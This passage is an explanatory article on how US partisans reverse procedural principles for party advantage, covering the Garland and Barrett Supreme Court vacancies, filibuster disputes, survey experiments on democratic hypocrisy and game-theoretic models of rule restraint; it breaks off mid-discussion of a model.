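# Party interest, principle and motivated reasoning in politics

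## What does it mean to put party interest before principle?

People in politics often defend a rule while it helps their party and attack it once it helps the other side. They are partisan actors, meaning politicians, parties, officials and voters who want one party to win and act partly for that reason. Party interest is whatever raises a party's chances of winning office or getting its way in office. A procedural principle is a claim about how officials may use power that its holder says binds whichever party is in office. The two conflict when a rule that a party has defended gets in its way. Political scientists, game theorists and psychologists have studied what partisan actors do then. Most of their evidence is American, as is the example that follows.

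### Two Supreme Court vacancies

US Supreme Court justices serve for life. The president nominates them, and the Senate must consent. Justice Antonin Scalia died on 13 February 2016, in Barack Obama's last year as president, and Obama nominated Judge Merrick Garland on 16 March, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nominations to the Supreme Court During Presidential Election Years (1900-Present)*. Obama was a Democrat, and Republicans held the Senate. Their leader, Mitch McConnell, refused to let the Senate consider Garland. He said in the Senate Republican Leader's *McConnell On Supreme Court Nomination* (2016) that the decision was "about a principle, not a person", and that the people should have a voice in filling the seat because an election was under way. He called this the Biden Rule, after Joe Biden, who as Democratic chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee had said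 in 1992 that the Senate should put off any nomination until the campaign was over.

Democrats responded with a principle of their own. Clinton said in *Hillary Clinton Statement on President Obama's Supreme Court Nomination* that the Senate's obligation to consider a nominee does not depend on the president's party, and that the Constitution makes no exception for election years. The Senate never voted on Garland. Donald Trump, a Republican, won the presidency and filled the seat with Neil Gorsuch.

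Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg died on 18 September 2020, less than seven weeks before the presidential election. That same day, in the Senate Republican Leader's *McConnell Statement on the Passing of Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg* (2020), McConnell promised a vote on Trump's nominee. He argued that voters had elected the Senate of 2016 to check the president, whereas they had elected the current one to work with Trump. Biden, by then the Democratic candidate, wanted the Senate to wait until voters had chosen a president. In Rev's *Joe Biden Philadelphia Speech Transcript Sept. 20* (2020), he said that Republicans had set this standard when it served them and could not drop it four years later. The Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett eight days before the election.

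Both parties had therefore changed sides on whether a Senate should act on a nomination in an election year. A simple way to expose such a change is the reversal test, which means describing the same act with the parties swapped and seeing whether the judgement changes. Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, had invited people to apply this test to him. "I want you to use my words against me," he said in 2016, if a Republican president should ever face a vacancy in the last year of his first term. In October 2018 he again promised that if a seat came open in Trump's last year, after the primaries had begun, the Senate would wait for the election, and he added, "Hold the tape," as Political Wire's *GOP Senators Said They Would Not Confirm New Justice* (2020) recounts. In September 2020, as chairman of the Judiciary Committee, Graham promised to move Trump's nominee along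 quickly.

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said that the McConnell rule had been "nothing more than a McConnell ruse" (Congressional Record, 2020). He was accusing McConnell of bad faith, which means giving a principle as one's reason while being ready to drop it when it stops helping one's side. The accusation concerns McConnell's state of mind in 2016, and the reversal in 2020 is only indirect evidence of that. Politicians can also act in their party's interest without bad faith. Trump, for example, gave no principle that he could betray when he explained the difference between 2016 and 2020. He said that "when you have the votes, you can sort of do what you want", according to Law360's *McConnell Defends Election-Year Plan To Replace Ginsburg*.

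### Four explanations of a reversal

The most charitable explanation is that the two cases really differ. McConnell made this argument at length on 21 September 2020 (Senate Republican Leader, *McConnell*, 2020). He said that six times before 2016, a president had sent a nomination for a vacancy arising in a presidential election year to a Senate controlled by the opposite party, and most of those nominations had failed. When the same party held the presidency and the Senate, he said, seven of eight such nominations had succeeded. On this view, his rule had always been about divided government.

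A claimed difference between two cases is more credible if the politician drew it before knowing whom it would help, and if he sticks to it when it hurts his side. McConnell can partly claim the first. He mentioned divided government nine days after Scalia's death, in the Senate Republican Leader's *The American People Should Have a Voice in the Selection* (2016), and BuzzFeed News' *Mitch McConnell Said The Senate Will Vote On Trump's Replacement* notes that he had long said he would fill a vacancy in 2020. But his main argument in 2016 was that the people should decide, which applied at least as well in September 2020, when the election was much closer. CBS News' *Here's what Mitch McConnell said about not filing a Supreme Court vacancy* points out that he had stopped making that argument.

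McConnell's historical claim was also weaker than he made it sound. He said in 2020 that no Senate since the 1880s had confirmed an opposite-party president's nominee in a presidential election year. But a Democratic Senate confirmed Ronald Reagan's nominee Anthony Kennedy in 1988, as PBS's *Senate Republicans repeat no SCOTUS confirmation this year* had pointed out four years earlier. McConnell's narrower 2016 claim covered only vacancies that *arose* in an election year, which excluded Kennedy's seat because Reagan had nominated him the autumn before. Even that version proves little, because for most of the period since 1888 no president had asked an opposite-party Senate to fill an election-year vacancy. The Congressional Research Service counted six nominations to seats that were vacant in election years between 1900 and Garland's nomination, and the Senate confirmed all six.

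A reversal may instead follow from a conditional principle, a commitment to keep a rule as long as the other side keeps it too. Graham gave this reason alongside the first one in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Graham to Committee Democrats* (2020). He wrote that Democrats had treated Republican nominees, above all Brett Kavanaugh in 2018, far worse than Republicans had treated Democratic ones, so there were already two sets of rules. Someone who holds a conditional principle should depart from the rule after the rival's breach, whether or not he gains by it, and return to it when the rival does. The explanation is more credible if he announced the condition beforehand. Graham's timing weakens this explanation, because he made his "Hold the tape" promise after the Kavanaugh hearings that he later cited to justify breaking it. He also ends the letter with an expectation of bad faith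 rather than a response to a breach: "if the shoe were on the other foot, you would do the same."

Another possibility is knowing opportunism, in which the actor sees that the cases are alike and chooses his party anyway. The best evidence would be private words that contradict the public ones. Failing that, one can look for reasons that keep changing while the desired result stays fixed, and for a principle that has never worked against its holder's interests. A milder variety involves norms that nobody has settled. In *Institutional flip-flops*, a note on a paper he wrote with Cass Sunstein, the law professor Posner observes that reversals can come from each side trying to get such a norm settled in its own favour. It would be too strong to say that an actor who does this is breaking a rule he accepts.

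The last possibility is that the actor believes every word. In motivated reasoning, what people want to be true shapes what they conclude, usually without their noticing. A senator reasoning this way would find the divided-government precedents convincing in 2020, but would have found them irrelevant if the parties had been reversed. He would say the same thing in private as in public, and would keep saying it even if honesty hurt him, whereas an opportunist would not. Both would give the same floor speech, so speeches can't show which kind of senator is speaking. Researchers have had to turn to experiments, in which they can vary the party label on an identical act or pay people for accuracy, but the meaning of the results is disputed.

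Democrats now face another reversal test. They won control of the Senate in November 2026, with Trump still in the White House, and will hold at least 54 of its 100 seats from January 2027. Jalonick (2026) reports in *Senate Democrats will not let Trump put a 'right-winger' on the Supreme* that Schumer would not say whether he would hold a Supreme Court vacancy open until after the next presidential election, but promised that "we're not going to allow a right-winger on the court". Democrats could keep that promise without contradicting what Clinton said in 2016 if they gave nominees a hearing and voted them down, but not if they refused to consider anyone. Phil Brest, who heads the progressive American Constitution Society, expects his side "to follow the McConnell precedent", according to Roll Call's *Replacing Alito on the court?* (2026). A blockade beginning in 2027 would go further than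 that precedent, since 2027 is not an election year. Democrats could most easily defend it by appealing to a conditional principle, and one sign that they meant it would be an offer to restore prompt votes if Republicans agreed to do the same.

### Two senses of "rational"

Whether any of this is rational depends on the kind of rationality. Instrumental rationality is choosing what best serves one's goals, and epistemic rationality is believing what the evidence supports. If McConnell's goal was a conservative Court, both of his decisions served it very well, whatever he believed about the precedents. His claim about the years since the 1880s was wrong as worded, however useful it was. Similarly, a voter's opinion of the Barrett vote will not change the outcome, but sharing her friends' opinion makes her life more pleasant, so a belief she holds on poor evidence may serve her goals well.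 Conversely, a Republican senator who judged the two cases alike and said so might have been right on the evidence and lost the next primary for it.

Of the four explanations, only motivated reasoning by definition involves a fault in how a person forms beliefs. An opportunist may see the facts clearly, in which case any fault he has is a moral one.

The usual standard for epistemic rationality is Bayes' rule. Under this rule, the odds one should give a claim after seeing evidence (the posterior) equal the odds one gave it before (the prior) multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose everyone agrees that McConnell's conduct in 2020 was four times as likely if he had acted in bad faith in 2016 as if he had not. A Democrat who began at even odds that he had acted in bad faith moves to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. A Republican who began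 at 1 to 9 moves to 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent. Both have followed the rule, yet they still disagree about whether he was probably in bad faith. Disagreement between partisans is therefore not enough to show that either is biased.

The prisoner's dilemma is the basic model of instrumental rationality between rivals. Suppose Republicans and Democrats will each control the Senate once while the other party holds the presidency, and the rule is that the Senate gives the president's nominee a fair vote. Each party chooses whether to keep or break the rule without knowing the other's choice. In the table, the first number in each pair is the Republicans' payoff and the second is the Democrats'. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

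| | Democrats keep the rule | Democrats break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Republicans keep the rule** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Republicans break the rule** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Democrats keep the rule, Republicans get 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If Democrats break it, Republicans get 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. Breaking the rule is better for Republicans either way, and the same is true for Democrats, so two instrumentally rational parties end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by keeping the rule. Casey Burgat of George Washington University described something like this mutual rule-breaking to Roll Call, saying that presidents would get a justice only when their party also held the Senate.

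The model fits only if each party would rather both kept the rule than both broke it. A Republican who cared more about the present conservative majority than about all future vacancies might not have that preference, and he would face no dilemma because he would want to break the rule. The game above is also played only once, whereas real parties face each other repeatedly, and repetition can make keeping a rule the self-interested choice.

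### Legal acts that break expectations

No court could have ordered McConnell to hold a hearing. The rules most exposed to party interest often rest more on expectation than on law. Legal scholars call it constitutional hardball when officials use their legal powers to break settled expectations for partisan advantage. In *Constitutional Hardball*, the law professor Tushnet (2004) identified three features of the practice: it is defensible under standard constitutional doctrine, though sometimes only barely; it is inconsistent with settled understandings that underlie the written Constitution; and control of the whole national government is at stake. Tushnet has found examples in both parties, though Salon's *Tilting the playing field* (2018) sides with those who think Republicans play hardball far more often.

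The refusal to consider Garland fits the description well. Barrett's confirmation is a harder case, because the Senate ordinarily votes on nominees. But no earlier Senate had confirmed a justice fewer than 105 days before a presidential election, according to Congressional Research Service figures in Hobnob Blog's *Senate Confirmation of Supreme Court Nominations During Presidential Election Years* (2020).

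Forbearance, the opposite of hardball, means declining to use a legal power to its limit against one's rivals. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt made the term prominent in *How Democracies Die* (2018). They define it as avoiding acts that respect the letter of the law but obviously violate its spirit, and they count the Garland blockade as an extraordinary breach. They write that since 1866 the Senate had let every president fill a Supreme Court vacancy if he tried to do so before his successor was elected. McConnell cited much the same history to argue that his refusal was the norm.

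That clash supports Ingham's argument in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability* (2025) that "spirit" is the wrong test. If all hundred senators agreed to abolish the filibuster, the rule that lets a minority block most bills, they might violate the spirit of a chamber built to slow majorities down, but there would be no reason to expect harm to democracy. Ingham would reserve the word "forbearance" for holding back from acts that follow democracy's rules when not everyone knows that they do. When an official goes ahead with such an act, some citizens protest and others don't. Both groups may be sincere, but each has reason to suspect the other of caring only about its party, and that suspicion makes it harder for them to act together against a real abuse of power later.

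## Do partisans change their principles when their side stands to gain?

Each party reversed itself once over the Supreme Court vacancies, but the Senate filibuster has given both many more chances to do so, because long-serving senators have had to take a position on the same rule from the majority and from the minority. Ending debate on most bills, known as cloture, takes 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so 41 senators can block a bill that the other 59 support. The Constitution does not mention the filibuster. Mesa explains in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (2026) that it grew out of a change in 1806 that removed the Senate's procedure for ending debate by a simple majority. Senators once had to keep talking on the floor to delay a bill, but today they need only object.

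In the short run, the filibuster helps whichever party is in the minority, so senators who cared only about the next vote would defend it in the minority and attack it in the majority. In *Politics or Principle* (1997), the political scientists Binder and Smith thought this explanation was closer to the truth than senators' own claim that they resist changing the rules out of a commitment to deliberation. Senators with that commitment would defend long debate even on bills they wanted to pass. Binder and Smith proposed lowering the number of votes needed to end debate while giving senators more time to debate controversial bills. Senators who valued only the debate, and not the power to block bills, would have little reason to object.

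### Judges and the "nuclear option"

The modern dispute over the filibuster began with judicial nominees. In 2003 Democrats, then in the minority, filibustered six of George W. Bush's appeals court nominees, and in 2004 they filibustered four more, according to The Washington Times (2017). By 2005 Republicans held 55 Senate seats and were threatening to end the filibuster for judicial nominees, a step that Republican senator Trent Lott called "the nuclear option". Seven senators from each party then made a deal. The seven Democrats agreed to stop filibustering judicial nominees except in extraordinary circumstances, and the seven Republicans agreed not to vote to change the rule. This left neither party with enough votes to break the deal, the Bipartisan Policy Center notes.

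The truce lasted until 2011, when the Republican minority filibustered one of Barack Obama's appeals court nominees. In November 2013 the Democratic majority carried out the threat that Republicans had made in 2005. KASU's *A Quick History Of Filibuster Flip-Flops* (2013), an NPR report, compares what four leading politicians said that week with what they had said eight years earlier.

| | 2005, Republican majority | 2013, Democratic majority |
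|---|---|---|
| **Harry Reid (Democrat)** | No one should change a Senate rule "willy-nilly" | Adapting the rules is "just common sense" |
| **Barack Obama (Democrat)** | One party should not change the rules in the middle of the game | Obstruction has gone far beyond what is normal |
| **Mitch McConnell (Republican)** | Any president's judicial nominees should get an up-or-down vote | Democrats are making a power grab |
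| **John Cornyn (Republican)** | Letting 51 votes confirm a judge is the Senate's tradition | Democrats are breaking the rules for partisan power |

McConnell is the easiest to fault for inconsistency, because he said in 2005 that his principle applied "regardless of party". Obama and Reid had a better excuse, since they could say that Republicans were now blocking far more than Democrats had under Bush, and that a rule senators once used rarely can become intolerable when they use it all the time. But Republicans had also complained of unprecedented obstruction in 2005, and neither Democrat had accepted that as a reason to change the rule.

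The written rule still requires three-fifths of the Senate for cloture. The Congressional Research Service's *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc* (2025) describes how a majority gets around it. After a cloture vote fails, the Senate votes to reconsider it, and the minority then cannot filibuster what comes next. A senator claims that a simple majority is enough. The presiding officer rules that it is not, the senator appeals, and a simple majority overturns the ruling, which sets a new precedent. This is a clear case of constitutional hardball because every step is legal but the result contradicts the text of the rule.

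Democrats used the device on 21 November 2013 for executive nominees and for judges below the Supreme Court (Congressional Research Service, *Majority Cloture for Nominations*, 2013). Republicans extended it to the Supreme Court on 6 April 2017 (Congressional Research Service, *Senate Proceedings Establishing Majority Cloture for Supreme Court Nominations*) and confirmed Neil Gorsuch the next day. In September 2025 a Republican majority used it again so that the Senate could confirm executive nominees in groups, and one resolution listed 48 nominees.

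Neither party has given up a power that the other seized. When McConnell became majority leader in 2015, little more than a year after condemning the Democrats' power grab, he kept the new threshold. He could argue that restoring the old one would bind only Republicans, since Democrats could abolish it again once they returned to power.

### Majorities that kept the filibuster for bills

The filibuster for ordinary bills has survived, even though Republicans have controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress twice since 2013, and Democrats once. This is the best evidence that party interest does not decide everything, but it needs careful interpretation.

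In April 2017, 61 senators from both parties signed a letter urging Mitch McConnell to preserve the legislative filibuster, according to Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026). The Republicans who signed were giving up their party's chance to pass bills without Democratic votes. The Democrats gave up nothing by signing, since they were in the minority. They faced a harder choice in January 2022, when they held the majority and Chuck Schumer forced a vote on weakening the filibuster to pass a voting rights bill.

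Forty-eight senators, including Schumer, voted for the change. Jipping (2022), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, pointed out in *Congressional Democrats Used To Feel Differently About the Filibuster* that Schumer, Biden and Obama had been among the loudest opponents of abolition in 2005. Chris Coons of Delaware, who had organised the 2017 letter with the Republican Susan Collins, also voted for the change. He could argue that his vote was consistent with the letter, which had promised to protect senators' ability "to engage in extended debate", because the 2022 proposal would have let opponents of the bill keep blocking it for as long as they were willing to stand and talk.

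The proposal failed because two Democrats, Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, voted with the Republicans. Defying their party did not necessarily go against their own interests. Manchin represented West Virginia, which Donald Trump had won by almost 40 points, and a reputation for resisting other Democrats was useful to him there. Smith, who had written the 1997 book with Binder, later replied that the two senators' arguments failed to account for how thoroughly conservative populism had changed the Senate.

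Republicans faced the same choice in 2026. Trump spent much of the year pressing them to abolish the filibuster to pass the SAVE America Act, an elections bill that includes voter identification rules. John Thune, the majority leader, repeatedly said he did not have the votes. Senator John Curtis of Utah wrote that he would not support abolition under any circumstance, and warned that the next majority would destroy the agenda of any party that tried it. His warning appeals to the party's long-term interest as much as to principle. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota said another 25 or 30 Republican senators agreed with him but would not say so aloud. If he was right, more Republicans wanted to keep the filibuster than the public record shows, because some were afraid to contradict Trump.

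Other Republicans moved the opposite way. Mike Lee of Utah signed the 2017 letter defending the filibuster, but by 2026 he was leading the campaign to abolish it. Cornyn came out for abolition in March, while fighting a primary against Ken Paxton, and said that the elections bill mattered more. Trump endorsed Paxton, Cornyn lost, and at the end of July he posted a link to Curtis's defence of the filibuster without comment, as Roll Call reports. The link does not prove what Cornyn believes, but the timing is what one would expect if his public position had followed his electoral needs. He was at least candid in March, since he put the bill ahead of the rule and did not claim to be bound by it.

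Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, their largest majority since 2009, but they disagree about what to do with it (Greene, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, 2026). Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who called the filibuster "anti-democratic", lost the party leadership vote to Schumer by 38 to 12 on 1 December. Asked that day about abolishing the filibuster, Schumer said only that Democrats would discuss it "at great length" (Stella, *Schumer evades question on ending filibuster after being elected Democratic Senate leader*, 2026). Van Hollen does not want a Senate that passes bills with little or no debate. In a letter to colleagues, he distinguished extended debate from "blocking legislation while sitting at home", which is close to the distinction Binder and Smith drew in 1997.

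If Democrats keep the filibuster in 2027, that will be weak evidence that they are acting on principle. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, so abolishing it would help them pass few new laws before then. *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (Independent Voter News, 2026) makes the same point. Democrats will give up more by keeping the filibuster if they win the presidency in 2028 and hold the Senate. When Fox News asked Schumer in November whether he would support abolition in that case, he did not answer.

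Meanwhile, Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Republican who is about to retire, have proposed a smaller reform. It would keep the 60-vote threshold, let bipartisan bills pass by a simple majority, and cut the floor time after a successful cloture vote from 30 hours to 12. The package needs 67 votes, so neither party can impose it on the other.

### Why officials reverse themselves

In *Institutional Flip-Flops* (2016), Posner and Sunstein offer four explanations for records like these. They give most weight to merits bias, a form of motivated reasoning in which a person's short-term political commitments make a complicated question about institutions seem to have an obvious answer. The second is knowing opportunism.

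The third is compromise inside a group. A court or a party caucus can contradict itself over time without any member changing his mind, because each decision is a bargain among people with different views. *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 presidential election, may be an example. The conservative justices relied on a broad reading of the Constitution's equal protection guarantee that was hard to reconcile with their other opinions. On some accounts, several of them preferred a different legal argument but could not find a majority for it.

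The last explanation is learning. People who have lived under a powerful president may come to want tighter limits on all presidents. John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, describes his own change of mind this way. He campaigned in 2022 to abolish the filibuster, but in July 2026 he called that position "horribly wrong", saying Trump's victory had shown him how chaotic a Senate run by simple majority could be. His new view suited his party while it was in the minority. If he changed his mind because of learning rather than merits bias, he should still hold that view in January, when it will start to hinder his party.

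Posner and Sunstein tested for merits bias with two surveys that asked different groups of people about the same conduct, naming George W. Bush in one version of a question and Obama in the other. They concluded that merits bias plays a significant part in these reversals.

Tushnet (2016), in *Politics as Rational Deliberation or Theater*, doubts that Posner and Sunstein have shown much flip-flopping. He argues that only individuals can flip-flop, whereas Posner and Sunstein mostly write about "Republicans" and "Democrats". He lists 34 members of the Democratic caucus of 2013 and 2014 who had not been in the Senate in 2005 and 2006. With that many newcomers, the party's position could have changed even if no senator changed theirs. Tushnet concedes that the 2013 vote probably needed some Democrats to reverse themselves. The paired statements of Reid, Obama, McConnell and Cornyn also largely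 answer his objection, at least for party leaders, though they can't show how common such reversals are among ordinary senators.

He makes a similar objection to the surveys. No one who answered the question about Bush also answered the one about Obama, so no one can have given inconsistent answers. That is correct, but such a survey can still show that a double standard exists. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 60 per cent of the Democrats who read about Obama approve of what he did, and 40 per cent of those who read about Bush approve of the same act. If the versions were assigned at random, the two groups should be alike apart from sampling error. At least 20 per cent of Democrats would then approve of the act under Obama but not under Bush, and the share could be as high as 60 per cent. The survey cannot show which Democrats they are.

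Tushnet would prefer to ask the same people both questions, and he guesses that almost none would say Bush was right and Obama wrong, or the reverse. He may be right, but people who see the questions together can notice the inconsistency and correct or hide it. A result near zero therefore would not show that they judge presidents even-handedly when they hear about one at a time, as they usually do.

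Tushnet's point about distinguishing cases is harder to answer. Lawyers can nearly always find some respectable difference between two cases, and Posner and Sunstein do not demand a very good one. In 2010, Democrats used reconciliation, a procedure that lets budget bills pass with 51 votes, to help enact Obama's health care law. Republicans complained, although they had often used the procedure themselves. Tushnet replies on their behalf that earlier uses had won votes from both parties and had not created major social programmes. If that distinction is good enough, very few politicians will count as having flip-flopped. A stricter standard would accept only distinctions that politicians drew before they needed them.

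Tushnet prefers a version of the learning explanation for the remaining reversals. In these years, senators discovered that the parties had become far more hostile and disciplined and that older norms no longer worked. Some kept to those norms too long, and others abandoned them too early and had to retreat. This could explain why both parties now accept simple-majority votes on judges. It explains less well why, at each stage, the senators who had learned that the old rule was obsolete were so often in the majority.

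Tushnet also suggests that politics is partly theatre, in which politicians say what suits their role. The few real flip-floppers may be charming rogues who know their audience never took their reasons seriously. If so, the charge of bad faith is weaker, because no one has been fooled. Some politicians do seem to speak this way, but when Lindsey Graham said "Hold the tape", he was asking people to take him at his word.

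### Voters and undemocratic candidates

Voters could discourage reversals by punishing them. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik measured how willing Americans are to do this. They showed people in a national sample pairs of invented candidates for a state legislature and asked which candidate in each pair they would vote for. The candidates' party, policies and personal characteristics varied at random. Some candidates also held a position that violated a democratic principle, for example that the governor should ignore court rulings by judges whom the other party had appointed, or that the state should close polling stations in areas where the other party was strong. Because they assigned these positions at random, they could work out how many votes a candidate lost by holding one.

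Undemocratic candidates lost 11.7 per cent of their vote share overall. In match-ups that resembled real elections, with a Democrat running against a Republican, they lost only 3.5 per cent. A candidate expecting 55 per cent of the vote would still win comfortably after a loss of that size, and many American districts are safer than that.

Graham and Svolik's model of the voter explains why the penalty shrinks. Each voter weighs a candidate's party and policies against his respect for democracy. Suppose an undemocratic position counts as much to a Republican voter as 10 points of policy. If her party's candidate takes such a position and she thinks the Democrat's platform is only 6 points worse, she votes for the Democrat. If she thinks it is 15 points worse, she stays with the Republican, even though she dislikes what he has done. As the parties move further apart, more voters who value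 democracy make the second choice. Consistent with this, Graham and Svolik found that people with stronger partisanship or more extreme policy views punished undemocratic candidates less, as did voters choosing between candidates whose platforms were far apart.

People may be more willing to reject their party's candidate in a survey than in a polling booth, so Graham and Svolik also looked at a real election. On the eve of Montana's special election for the House of Representatives in May 2017, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many Montanans had already voted by post, so comparing postal votes with those cast on the day gives an estimate of how the assault affected his support. He lost some voters, mostly in politically moderate areas, but strongly partisan areas still backed him, and he won. An assault differs from an attack on the rules of democracy, and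 people who vote by post differ from those who vote in person, so the case is useful mainly as a rough check on the experiment's results.

Voters who choose an undemocratic candidate from their own party are not necessarily applying a double standard, because they might think the candidate's conduct is wrong and still prefer him. In *Democratic Hypocrisy and Out-group Threat* (2022), Gabor Simonovits, Jennifer McCoy and Levente Littvay tested for a double standard directly by asking Americans about measures that would weaken democratic norms and varying which party was in power. Both Democrats and Republicans were more willing to support the measures when their own side would be using them. Simonovits and his colleagues call this democratic hypocrisy.

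Some of these people may have an honest reason. A Democrat who thinks Republican presidents are more likely to abuse an emergency power could reasonably want only Democratic presidents to have it. Her answers would then reflect a difference in trust, which might or might not rest on good evidence. But limits on power exist largely because people disagree about whom to trust with it, and she could not also claim to oppose emergency powers on procedural principle.

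The voters Graham and Svolik describe knowingly accept a candidate's undemocratic behaviour for the sake of something else. In *Rationalizing Democracy* (2023), Suthan Krishnarajan argues that many people never face that choice, because they adjust their idea of what is democratic. In experiments in the United States and 22 democracies, he varied what a politician did and whether the respondent would like the resulting policy, and asked how democratic the behaviour was. People tended to see undemocratic acts as democratic when the acts advanced policies they wanted, and ordinary democratic acts as undemocratic when they disliked the policy.

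This is very close to merits bias, and it is some of the best evidence that the pattern is not unique to the United States. It also creates a problem for anyone who hopes to change voters' behaviour by persuading them to value democracy more, because voters who already think their side is the democratic one could respond by supporting it more strongly. A sceptic could reply that some respondents called the policy "undemocratic" only to express dislike of it, in which case their answers would reveal little about what they believed.

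### Where partisans do hold their own side to a standard

Not every experiment finds that voters excuse their own party. When researchers asked about officials who use their powers to retaliate against companies that have criticised them, voters punished an official of their own party more than one from the other party. A simple double standard would produce the opposite result. Voters may have had little support to withdraw from the other party's official in the first place. That explanation would make the finding less flattering to voters, but the finding would still matter in practice, because officials have most to fear from losing people who would otherwise vote for them.

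Voters' reactions may also depend on the norm. Many Republicans have long believed that government should leave business alone, and many Democrats have strong views about free speech, so people in both parties have reasons beyond party to dislike this kind of retaliation. Few people have equally firm views about cloture.

Politicians who break democratic rules often claim to be saving democracy. In experiments in the United States and Poland, attaching such justifications to acts that subverted democracy barely raised support. If voters reason as Krishnarajan describes, the justifications should have given them the excuse they needed. Poland is a useful comparison because its voters had recently lived through a long fight over their government's control of the courts, so the question was less hypothetical for them than for most people.

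This result is evidence against the idea that a leader can persuade large numbers of reluctant voters to accept a breach just by describing it as a defence of democracy. It doesn't refute Krishnarajan, because partisans who already like a policy may come up with their own reasons for thinking it democratic, in which case a politician's speech adds nothing, and those who dislike the policy may ignore the speech. Voters may respond differently when a leader instead justifies the breach by claiming that the other side broke the rules first.

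## When does self-interest lead rival parties to respect a shared rule?

Voters rarely abandon their own party's candidate over an undemocratic position, so a politician who cares only about winning has little to fear from them. He may have more to fear from the other party, which will probably hold the same powers before long. The one-off prisoner's dilemma omits this risk because it has no later rounds.

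The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued in 1991 that self-interest could sustain democracy's most basic rule, that whoever loses an election gives up power. Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, works the argument out in algebra. Suppose a party of the rich and a party of the poor can either keep holding elections or fight once for permanent control, and fighting would destroy part of the prize. Even a party that does not value democracy for its own sake will prefer elections if its chance of winning one is at least its chance of winning the fight multiplied by the share of the prize that would survive. If the rich have a 90 per cent chance of winning a fight that would destroy a fifth of the prize, they need to win at least 72 per cent of elections to prefer them. If the fight would destroy half, 45 per cent is enough.

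Disputes over the filibuster or electoral maps are less drastic, because the party in office can break the rule legally and nobody resorts to violence. Self-interest can still lead parties to respect the rule, but only under fairly narrow conditions.

### Parties that take turns in office

A simple model has two parties and an unwritten rule against tilting election procedures in one's own favour. When the party in office tilts, it gains g and the other party loses l. If nobody tilts, both get 0. Each party expects to hold office with probability p in each future period, and values a payoff next period at d times the same payoff now, where d, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. After any breach, whichever party is in office tilts in every later period.

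If the party in office keeps the rule, it gets 0 now and 0 in every later period. If it breaks the rule, it gets g now. In each later period it will either be in office and gain g, with probability p, or be out of office and lose l, with probability 1 − p. Its average loss in each of those periods is therefore:

(1 − p)l − pg

Losing 1 in every future period is as bad as losing d + d² + d³ + … today, which adds up to d/(1 − d). The party does better by keeping the rule if the gain from breaking it is no larger than the discounted loss that follows:

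g ≤ [d/(1 − d)] × [(1 − p)l − pg]

When the second bracket is positive, dividing both sides by it gives the condition for restraint:

d/(1 − d) ≥ g/[(1 − p)l − pg]

When that bracket is zero or negative, the party expects to do at least as well without the rule as with it, so restraint is not in its interest, however patient it is. The table applies the condition to invented numbers, with g = 1 throughout.

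| Chance of holding office (p) | Cost to the party out of office (l) | Average later loss per period | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | at least 5/9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | at least 2/3 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.2 | at least 5/6 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 0 | none is enough |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | none is enough |

If one party's chance of holding office is 0.6, the other's is 0.4. The weaker party would keep the rule with a discount factor of at least 5/9, but the stronger one needs at least 5/6, and the rule survives only if both keep it. Retaliation does not deter a party that expects to win two elections in three, because its gains in office will make up for its losses out of office.

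In the last row, the parties are evenly matched, but a breach harms the victim only as much as it benefits the party in office. Each party's later gains and losses then cancel out, so the party in office has no net future loss to deter it and breaks the rule. Contests over legislative seats can be like this, because each seat one party wins is a seat the other loses. Self-interest deters a breach only if the parties believe it would harm the victim more than it would benefit the party in office.

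The game is only an illustration and omits important factors. For example, it holds p fixed, although parties usually tilt election rules to raise it. If a breach raised a party's chance of holding office from 0.5 to 0.6, the party would need a discount factor of 5/6 instead of 2/3 to resist. If the breach raised its chance to 2/3, nothing would deter it.

The game also assumes that everyone recognises a breach. A law requiring photo identification at the polls may be an attempt to keep opponents from voting or an honest precaution against fraud, and the other party has to guess which. Fearon studies a similar problem between citizens and a ruler. When citizens have only a rough idea of what the ruler has done, they must sometimes rebel against an honest ruler, or the threat of rebellion will not keep rulers honest. Parties that retaliate on suspicion would likewise punish some innocent acts,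 and how often would depend on their beliefs about each other's intentions.

Parties may fail to restrain themselves even when they are patient and breaches are clear. If each expects the other to tilt at every opportunity, whatever it does, then a party that holds back loses g and gets nothing in return. Constant tilting is therefore also an equilibrium, a pattern in which neither party can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. Fearon's citizens have the same difficulty, because nobody wants to protest alone. He argues that regular elections help them, since everybody notices when a ruler cancels one. By the same reasoning, parties should find it easier to defend a rule whose breach would be obvious than a vague expectation of fair play.

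Retaliation carries no penalty in this game, but in practice the public may dislike it. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) models a public that tolerates norm-breaking and disapproves of confrontation. Such a public could allow norm-breakers to persist even if the defenders of a norm would beat them in a direct contest. However, the evidence that people disapprove of confrontation comes from studies of uncivil television debates, and they may be more forgiving of a party that confronts a real breach.

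### How checks and balances can weaken restraint

A breach might hurt the victim more than it helps the party in office. *Veto Institutions, Hostage-taking, and Tacit Cooperation* (Fox and Polborn, 2022) models two parties that each have a good project, which helps its own side more than it hurts the other, and a bad project, which does the opposite. Suppose a good project is worth 0.75 to the party that wants it and −0.25 to the other, while a bad one is worth 0.25 and −0.75. Under a norm of restraint, whoever holds power passes both good projects and neither bad one, which gives each party 0.5.

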